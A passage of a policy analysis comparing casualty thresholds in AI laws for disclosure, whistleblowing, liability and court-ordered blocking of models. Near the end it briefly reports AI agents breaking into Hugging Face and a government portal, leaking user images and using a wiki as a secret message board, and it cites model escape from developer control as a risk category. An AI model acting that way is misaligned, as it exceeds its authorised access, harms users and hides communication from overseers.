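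An earlier draft of SB 53 would have required the attorney general to send legislators a proposal promptly after determining that developers with fewer resources might create substantial catastrophic risk, according to the California Assembly analysis from July 2025. The final act relies instead on yearly recommendations about the coverage definitions. Chilson advises companies that depend on the exemption to expect it to shrink or disappear.

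### What happens at the limit

Chilson also warns of cliff effects, in which a company avoids growing because crossing a limit would suddenly raise its costs, and gives France's 50-employee rule as an example. Many French labor laws begin to apply when a firm has 50 employees, including requirements to set up a works council and follow stricter procedures for large layoffs. A firm with 49 workers may therefore decide not to hire another, even if that person would be profitable to employ.

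Garicano, Lelarge and Van Reenen (2016) measured the effect with data on French firms from 1995 to 2007. The number of firms dropped sharply at 50 employees, with an unusually large group just below. From the size of this distortion, they estimated that the rules cost firms the equivalent of a 2.3% tax on labor. For a firm with 50 workers who each cost €40,000 a year, that would be €46,000 a year. They estimated the loss to the whole economy at 3.4% of GDP, or 1.3% if wages could fall freely. But some firms may have just reported fewer workers than they had, and Askenazy, Breda and Pecheu later attributed at least part of the drop at 50 employees to this.

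AI developers have much less reason to stop just below $500 million. Giving up even 2% growth at that point would cost a company $10 million in revenue, probably more than it would spend on paperwork. A company that triples its revenue every year would go from $400 million to $600 million in less than five months. The state laws use revenue from the preceding calendar year, so fast growth would more often delay coverage. If a developer's revenue rose from $100 million in 2027 to $2 billion in 2028, it wouldn't count as large until January 2029.

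The revenue limit is more likely to affect companies outside the AI industry, because it counts all of a company's revenue. Chilson cites an estimate that about 9,100 American companies, including banks, hospital systems and retailers, had sales above $500 million in 2024. If one of them trained its own frontier model, it would immediately have the full set of duties, while a startup with an identical model would not. Chilson expects most of these companies to license models instead, because training one is expensive. A retailer could also pay an independent startup $200 million to train a model, and the startup might remain below the limit.

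Audits will make crossing the limit more expensive. Latham & Watkins' *Illinois Joins Growing State-Level Effort to Regulate Frontier AI* (2026) calls Illinois's law the first in the country to require outside audits of large AI developers. The FRONTIER Act would also require them, and would add licensed verifiers at the second tier. Spreading duties over two tiers makes each step smaller, and using three-year totals makes one unusually good year less likely to push a company over the limit.

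Since 2020, many French rules have applied to a firm only after it has had at least 50 employees for five consecutive years. This delay gives growing firms time to prepare, but a similar one for AI developers could exempt a company from the main duties through several generations of its models.

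## One number used for disclosure, liability and blocking a model

Suppose a model helps someone release a gas that kills 70 people, which is below a harm threshold of 100 but above one of 50. Under a disclosure law, lowering the threshold from 100 to 50 would give the developer another risk to assess. Under a liability bill that Illinois legislators considered in 2026, the same change would have protected the developer from lawsuits by the victims' families.

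### Disclosure without a duty to act

SB 53 requires large developers to assess risks above the threshold and publish a summary. Americans for Responsible Innovation calls the act a good first step but objects that it doesn't require anyone to reduce the risk. A company could find that a model already in use poses a substantial catastrophic risk, publish the finding and leave the model running.

The act goes some way toward requiring safeguards, because a large developer must follow its own framework, but the company decides what the framework promises. Americans for Responsible Innovation points out that a company could write, in effect, that it does almost nothing about these risks because it considers them unimportant. A company could also drop a promise by publishing a new version of the framework, though it would have to give a justification.

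Supporters of disclosure expect customers, investors and journalists to put pressure on a company that admits to a serious danger. The group responds with a passage from the expert report that Governor Newsom commissioned, which says transparency alone is insufficient and cites the tobacco industry's success in distorting what the public understood. The group also quotes Newsom's verdict that the act "does a little, not enough".

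Because SB 53 doesn't forbid anything, setting its threshold too low would do little damage. If an assessor includes a risk that turns out to threaten only 20 people, the company has done some unnecessary paperwork. If the threshold is too high, the public may never hear about a real danger. The case for a lower threshold is therefore stronger in a disclosure law than in one that can take a product off the market.

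Companies still have a reason to want a high threshold. A developer that has called a risk "foreseeable and material" in a public report will have trouble arguing to a jury later that nobody could have foreseen it. Its lawyers may therefore prefer a narrow reading of the definition, even though no official can block the model because of the report.

### Employees who have to estimate casualties

SB 53 lets any employee report what they reasonably believe is a violation of the act. If a danger doesn't involve a violation, the act protects only "covered employees", whose work includes assessing or managing the risk of critical safety incidents. They must have reasonable cause to believe that a catastrophic risk poses a specific and substantial danger, so their protection depends on the 50-person threshold.

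A security engineer might learn that a model can guide someone through contaminating a small town's water supply, and guess that an attack would seriously injure between 20 and 80 people. The company could ask toxicologists for a better estimate, but the engineer may have to decide alone whether to speak up, and could lose their job by guessing wrong. The Institute for Law and AI (LawAI) worries that this will discourage people from speaking up, because the harm from a new kind of risk is so hard to calculate.

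LawAI adds that, under the act's wording, a risk of 49 deaths seems too small to report to the government. This slightly overstates the problem, since the act also counts serious injuries, and an attack that killed 49 people would almost certainly injure at least two more. A danger to 15 or 20 people is a better example. Other whistleblower laws set no such minimum, and New York's existing protections cover significant harm to a single person.

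The list of model behaviors and the single-incident rule also limit what employees can report. For example, a warning that criminals could direct a model in attacks on hospitals would not count as a report of catastrophic risk, however many patients were in danger.

An employee needs only reasonable cause, even if they turn out to be wrong about the number. In court, if the employee shows that the report contributed to their dismissal, the company must prove that it would have dismissed them anyway. Someone with weaker evidence can use the company's anonymous internal channel, which requires only good faith. But LawAI notes that if managers work out who sent an anonymous report and punish that person, a sincere belief without reasonable cause won't support a retaliation claim.

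The penalties for retaliation are also small. The state can fine a company at most $10,000, compared with $1 million for other violations of SB 53, although the employee can also sue for damages. Contractors have no clear protection, even though AI companies often hire them to look for dangerous behavior in models.

California enacted the whistleblower definition separately, so legislators could lower the harm threshold for employees' complaints without affecting companies' risk assessments. That would be reasonable, because an employee who complains is only requesting an investigation, which should require less evidence of severity than an order to withdraw a model.

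### A shield for the largest accidents

Illinois Senate Bill 3444 would have used a harm threshold to protect developers from lawsuits. According to *Illinois is OpenAI and Anthropic's latest battleground* (Munis, 2026), a developer would not have been liable for killing or seriously injuring 100 or more people, or for more than $1 billion in property damage, unless it caused the harm intentionally or recklessly. This protection would have covered cases where a model helped someone make or use a chemical, biological, radiological or nuclear weapon. Developers would have needed a public safety plan, but the bill included no way to enforce it.

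To win an ordinary negligence case, victims have to show that a company failed to take reasonable care. Recklessness is harder to prove because it generally means the company knew about a serious risk and disregarded it. Suppose a developer forgot to run a standard test for help with nerve agents, and someone then used its model to kill 120 people. Forgetting the test might be negligent, but it probably wouldn't be reckless, so the families would have had no claim against the developer under SB 3444. If the attack had killed 70 people and injured nobody else, the families could have sued for negligence.

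The bill would also have reversed which side wanted a higher casualty count. A company benefits under SB 53 when an assessor describes a harm as small, but under SB 3444 a company sued by 95 seriously injured people would have wanted the court to find five more. The victims' lawyers might have argued that some of their own clients weren't badly hurt.

OpenAI supported the bill, and a spokesperson told Wired that the bill's approach would reduce the risk of serious harm while still getting the technology to people and businesses. Anthropic opposed the bill. Cesar Fernandez, the company's head of state and local government relations, called it a "get-out-of-jail-free card". Anat Lior, a law professor at Drexel University, told Munis that companies engaged in highly dangerous activities typically have to pay regardless of their state of mind, and that it would be very hard to prove a developer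 had acted intentionally. Gabriel Weil of Touro University called the approach "pretty indefensible" because developers would get near total protection in return for a weak requirement.

Nuclear power offers a better argument for limiting liability. Congress passed the Price-Anderson Act in 1957 partly because private insurers would not cover the full cost of a reactor accident. The act caps the industry's liability, but it also requires reactor operators to carry insurance and contribute to a shared pool, which together provide about $16 billion per accident. SB 3444 would have limited developers' liability without setting aside any money for victims.

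Experts told Munis in April that the bill was unlikely to pass. Anthropic was supporting a different bill, SB 3261, which set up reporting for risks to 50 or more people but also made developers liable if a model seriously harmed a single child. Illinois instead enacted SB 315, which relies on disclosure and audits. It had broad support in the legislature (Edinger, 2026, *Illinois' Landmark AI Law Sets a New Standard for Oversight*), and both OpenAI and Anthropic endorsed it before it passed in May (Zimmermann, 2026, *Pritzker signs bill mandating third-party safety audits of AI models*). The two companies had disagreed about a threshold that limited lawsuits, but both accepted a similar threshold for reporting.

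### Strict liability above a similar line

The Future of Life Institute's model bill of July 2026 would impose strict liability above its own threshold, which for deaths is 100 in a single event or over 12 months. A developer whose model caused 120 deaths would have to pay for the harm even if it had taken every reasonable precaution, whereas SB 3444 would have excused a careful developer.

The institute compares frontier AI development to blasting, storing explosives and handling toxic chemicals, which remain dangerous even when people are careful. It also argues that victims can't realistically prove negligence, because the company holds the evidence about how it designed and trained its model. A developer could not defend itself by saying that the model had acted on its own or unexpectedly.

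The bill also covers attacks that use several companies' models, for which the disclosure laws have no rule. The developers of those models would be jointly and severally liable, so a victim could collect the full amount from any of them. That developer could then try to recover the others' shares. Businesses that only build products on someone else's model would be exempt, and a developer could not use a contract to make them pay its share.

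For five years, a company that publishes a model's weights would remain responsible for reasonably foreseeable catastrophic harm from the model or modified versions of it. The company would have little control over either, since it can't recall copies people have already downloaded. Supporters could say this lack of control is why it should think harder before publishing. Critics could reply that the rule would end most open releases of large models, including harmless ones, because no developer can predict what strangers will do with a model over five years.

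Strict liability normally depends on the activity, not the size of the accident, so the threshold doesn't fit well with the usual reason for it. A demolition company whose explosives crack one window has to pay for the window. Under the institute's bill, a family that lost one person to an AI model would still have to rely on existing law and would often have to prove fault, even though the evidence would be as hard to get as after 100 deaths. The threshold makes the bill less burdensome for developers, and presumably easier to pass, but it also makes a developer's liability jump at the 100th death.

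Developers' limited ability to pay also weakens liability. The institute warns of failures too large for any insurer to absorb, and some would be too large for a developer as well. If a company worth $20 billion contributed to a pandemic that cost $500 billion, victims could recover at most 4% of their losses from it. The threat of lawsuits would give the company no more reason to prevent a $500 billion disaster than a $20 billion one. Liability therefore works best for smaller catastrophes, where the company can pay for the harm. For the largest ones, governments need some way to act beforehand.

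### Anthropic's draft bill

Americans for Responsible Innovation argued in 2025 that a federal AI law would need emergency powers. Anthropic's chief executive, Dario Amodei, similarly wrote in a June 2026 essay that the government should be able to block or deter dangerous AI deployments, according to Axios' *Anthropic CEO says government should block dangerous AI* (2026). The company published a policy framework with the essay, then turned parts of the framework into a draft bill, which it showed to a few congressional offices.

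Politico published the confidential draft on October 16. Reuters' *Anthropic quietly pitches its own AI safety bill to lawmakers, Politico reports* (2026) summarizes the test for blocking a model's release or use. The model must pose a foreseeable, imminent risk of killing or seriously injuring more than 50 people, or of causing more than $1 billion in damage. The risk must come from a cyberattack, the creation or release of a biological weapon, or the model evading its developer's control. Novara Media's *Rogue AI Must Threaten 50 Lives Before Being Shut Down, Anthropic Suggests* (2026) quotes the draft's definition of catastrophic risk, which also includes California's single-incident rule.

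The procedure has several steps, as Stanciuc (2026), in *Anthropic to revise its leaked AI safety bill after a safety backlash*, and Hashim (2026), in *Anthropic's weak AI bill undermines its 'safety first' approach*, describe it:

1. An independent evaluator checks the developer's models. The developer can pay the evaluator, as long as the payment doesn't depend on the result.
2. An evaluator that finds an imminent risk has 72 hours to report it to the Commerce Department.
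3. To stop the model, the department has to petition a federal court and make its own detailed case, separate from anything the evaluator has said.
4. The judge decides every question "without deference" to the department or the evaluator, and must consider the harm that a blocking order would do to the developer, to users and to the public.

According to Novara Media, officials would also have to show that no alternative could prevent the catastrophe. No other agency or official could suspend a model. The draft would override state laws on disclosure, outside evaluation and incident reporting, including much of SB 53 and its counterparts in New York and Illinois.

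### Why "imminent" matters more than the number

Suppose an evaluator estimates a 5% chance that someone will use a model to kill 200 people within two years. The death toll is well above the casualty threshold, and a 5% chance is probably "material", so SB 53 would require a large developer to assess the risk. But a judge could easily decide that an attack at an unknown time within two years is not imminent. By the time the department could show that an attack was days away, the attacker might already have everything they needed from the model, in which case blocking the model would achieve little.

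Whether waiting is justified also depends on how bad the harm could be. If a model earns $20 billion a year, suspending it for a week costs its developer about $385 million. If we ignore users' losses and assume that the suspension would certainly prevent the harm, suspending the model to prevent a $1 billion accident is worthwhile only if the chance of the accident is above 38%. For a $1 trillion pandemic, a chance of about 1 in 2,600 would be enough. An imminence test that requires the same certainty for both will be too strict for the pandemic, too lenient for the smaller accident, or both.

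Zvi Mowshowitz, who writes a newsletter about AI, makes a related objection in *Anthropic Does Not Understand Why Its Draft Bill Was Unacceptable and Troubling* (2026). He argues that mistakes with frontier AI may be irreversible, so officials need to be able to take a model down first and argue afterward. He says the government already did this with Anthropic's Fable 5, but in an improvised way that harmed relations with allies and made American technology look unreliable. He would prefer a formal power that a company could quickly challenge in court.

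Anthony Cimino, Anthropic's head of federal affairs, compared the draft with the emergency powers for workplace safety and chemicals. The comparison supports using a court but not the number. Under the Occupational Safety and Health Act, the government can ask a federal court to stop a practice that could reasonably be expected to cause death or serious physical harm immediately. A danger to one worker is enough. A judge can issue a temporary order of up to five days without first notifying the employer. The toxic chemicals law refers to an imminent and unreasonable risk of "serious or widespread injury" and gives no casualty figure.

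A temporary order like this might satisfy some people on both sides. It would let officials stop a model for a few days while a judge considered the evidence, and would limit how much a company could lose through an official's mistake or abuse of power. It would be much less useful once a developer had published a model's weights, because no court could retrieve every copy.

### What the critics objected to

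Nathan Calvin, general counsel of the advocacy group Encode, said the draft made him "viscerally angry". Encode had accepted the same figures in a disclosure law when it sponsored SB 53, but Calvin objected to how the draft used them. He said it would probably make it harder for a court to block or restrict a frontier model, because it would stop state legislatures and courts from suspending one on catastrophic-risk grounds.

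Calvin also noted that the draft tells the judge to consider the harm from a blocking order but not the harm from not blocking the model. The judge would arguably have considered that second harm already when deciding whether there was an imminent catastrophic risk. But a judge could find such a risk and still refuse the order because it would harm the developer and its customers too much. The public's protection would then depend on the judge's own sense of proportion.

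Hashim, writing for the news site Transformer, judged Anthropic's draft much weaker than the FRONTIER Act, which would license private verifiers and have them weigh a model's benefits against its catastrophic risk. Evaluators under Anthropic's draft could certify themselves, and Charlie Bullock of LawAI predicted that they would compete to offer the cheapest and least bothersome audits. Such audits would also weaken the power to block a model because, as Mowshowitz points out, an evaluator chosen by the company may be the government's only source of information from inside the company.

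The draft would not let the Commerce Department set standards for evaluators or decide what counts as a safe model, so only Congress could tighten the rules. Nat Purser of AVERI said a law that overrides state safety laws should at least create a federal system that can change over time. But Hashim thought some parts of the draft, including its security requirements and its treatment of AI that automates AI research, were better than the FRONTIER Act.

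Novara Media reported that Nate Soares, who runs the Machine Intelligence Research Institute, was among the experts who warned that the bill would weaken existing safeguards and limit federal oversight. Mowshowitz called the combined requirements of an imminent threat and no alternative an "absurdly high bar" and said that passing the bill would leave people less safe than doing nothing. Whether he is right depends largely on how much existing state laws and federal powers would otherwise achieve. California's law doesn't let anyone block a model, but critics feared that this bill would take the place of a stronger one that Congress could pass later.

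The threshold would exclude accidents like the summer's. LawAI's *How to Make an AI Deal With China* lists several that OpenAI has admitted since its agents broke into Hugging Face. OpenAI's agents hijacked a German wiki to use as a secret message board, leaked images belonging to 53 ChatGPT users and broke into a nonpublic Australian government portal for Medicare. None came close to causing 50 casualties or $1 billion in damage. Under Anthropic's draft, the Commerce Department would have had to persuade a judge that something far worse was about to happen before it could stop the models.

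The single-incident rule would also have larger consequences in a blocking law. The department could not block a model that enabled a thousand $10 million break-ins a year, because no single break-in would be large enough.

### Anthropic's reply

Cimino replied that the draft's threshold came directly from California law, and that it would not free companies from liability, replace export controls or restrict the government's other tools for protecting the public. The last claim is hard to reconcile with the draft's ban on suspensions by any other agency or official, unless the ban covers only certain kinds of order. He said Anthropic wanted a court to be able to block a model quickly in an emergency, but also wanted a safeguard against abuse of that substantial power.

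That concern has some basis. The United States imposed export controls on Anthropic's Mythos and Fable models and lifted them after the company added safeguards. Hashim read the draft as the work of a company that wanted to protect itself from a capricious administration. A fixed number would make it harder for an administration to misuse a blocking power against a company it disliked, because officials would at least have to produce evidence of a very large harm.

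Citing California is a weaker defense. California's legislators chose the figures for a law that requires a company that crosses the threshold to write about a risk. They never had to decide how many people must be in danger before the government can stop a model. Anthropic could also have reconsidered California's harm threshold, as it did the threshold for training compute. Its June framework would have covered models trained with more than 10^25 operations, one-tenth of California's figure, according to The Next Web's *Anthropic wants governments to have the power to block dangerous AI deployments*.

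A reasonable argument for a high blocking threshold is that turning off a model that millions of people use could disrupt hospitals and businesses, so the danger should be serious enough to justify it. Mark Neely, a business adviser, also points out in *Anthropic drafted an AI safety bill with court-enforced release blocks* (2026) that setting a threshold for blocking doesn't mean smaller harms are acceptable. But delaying a model that nobody uses yet would disrupt far less, and the draft applies the same figures to both. A lower threshold before release and a higher one afterward would better match the disruption caused by blocking at each stage.

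Cimino conceded that it was "probably time to re-evaluate thresholds" so that the national standard would be as strong as possible. Mowshowitz agreed that the figures had always been a compromise between safety advocates, who wanted them lower, and industry, which wanted them higher. He thought the balance of power had since changed, partly because the attack on Hugging Face had given people a real example to discuss. Anthropic made a firmer promise about state laws. It called its wording on which ones the bill would override "not precise enough" and said it would rewrite it to give states a clearer role.

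*We Must Pace the Frontier, Part 2* (Amodei, 2026), published on November 30, outlines possible legislation but is not a revised bill. It proposes five principles: risk assessments, testing and audits, evaluators who work inside the companies, speed limits to prevent AI from fully taking over its own improvement, and measures to slow progress at the frontier. A speed limit could work without a harm threshold, because officials would measure how fast a company was automating its research instead of predicting how many people a model might injure. That measurement may be difficult. *Dario Amodei Again Urges Congress to Regulate AI* (Terry, 2026) reports that Amodei's proposals have had a chilly reception outside Anthropic.

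### What a lower number would change

Someone could consistently want a threshold of ten people for disclosure, one for whistleblowers and 50 for switching off a widely used model. Using a single figure makes companies' published assessments easier to compare, but it has no such benefit for lawsuits or blocking orders. The table shows how lowering each threshold from 100 people to 50 would change what happens after an attack that killed 70 people and injured nobody else.

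| Use of the threshold | What would change for the attack with 70 deaths | Effect on the developer's obligations |
|---|---|---|
| Disclosure, as in SB 53 | A large developer would have to assess the risk and publish a summary | Stronger |
| Whistleblower protection, as in SB 53 | A covered employee could warn of the danger with protection from retaliation | Stronger |
| Liability shield, as in Illinois SB 3444 | Families could no longer sue the developer for negligence | Weaker |
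| Strict liability, as in the July 2026 model bill | Families would no longer have to prove that the developer was at fault | Stronger |
| Blocking a model, as in Anthropic's draft | The government could ask a court to stop the model if the attack were imminent | Stronger |
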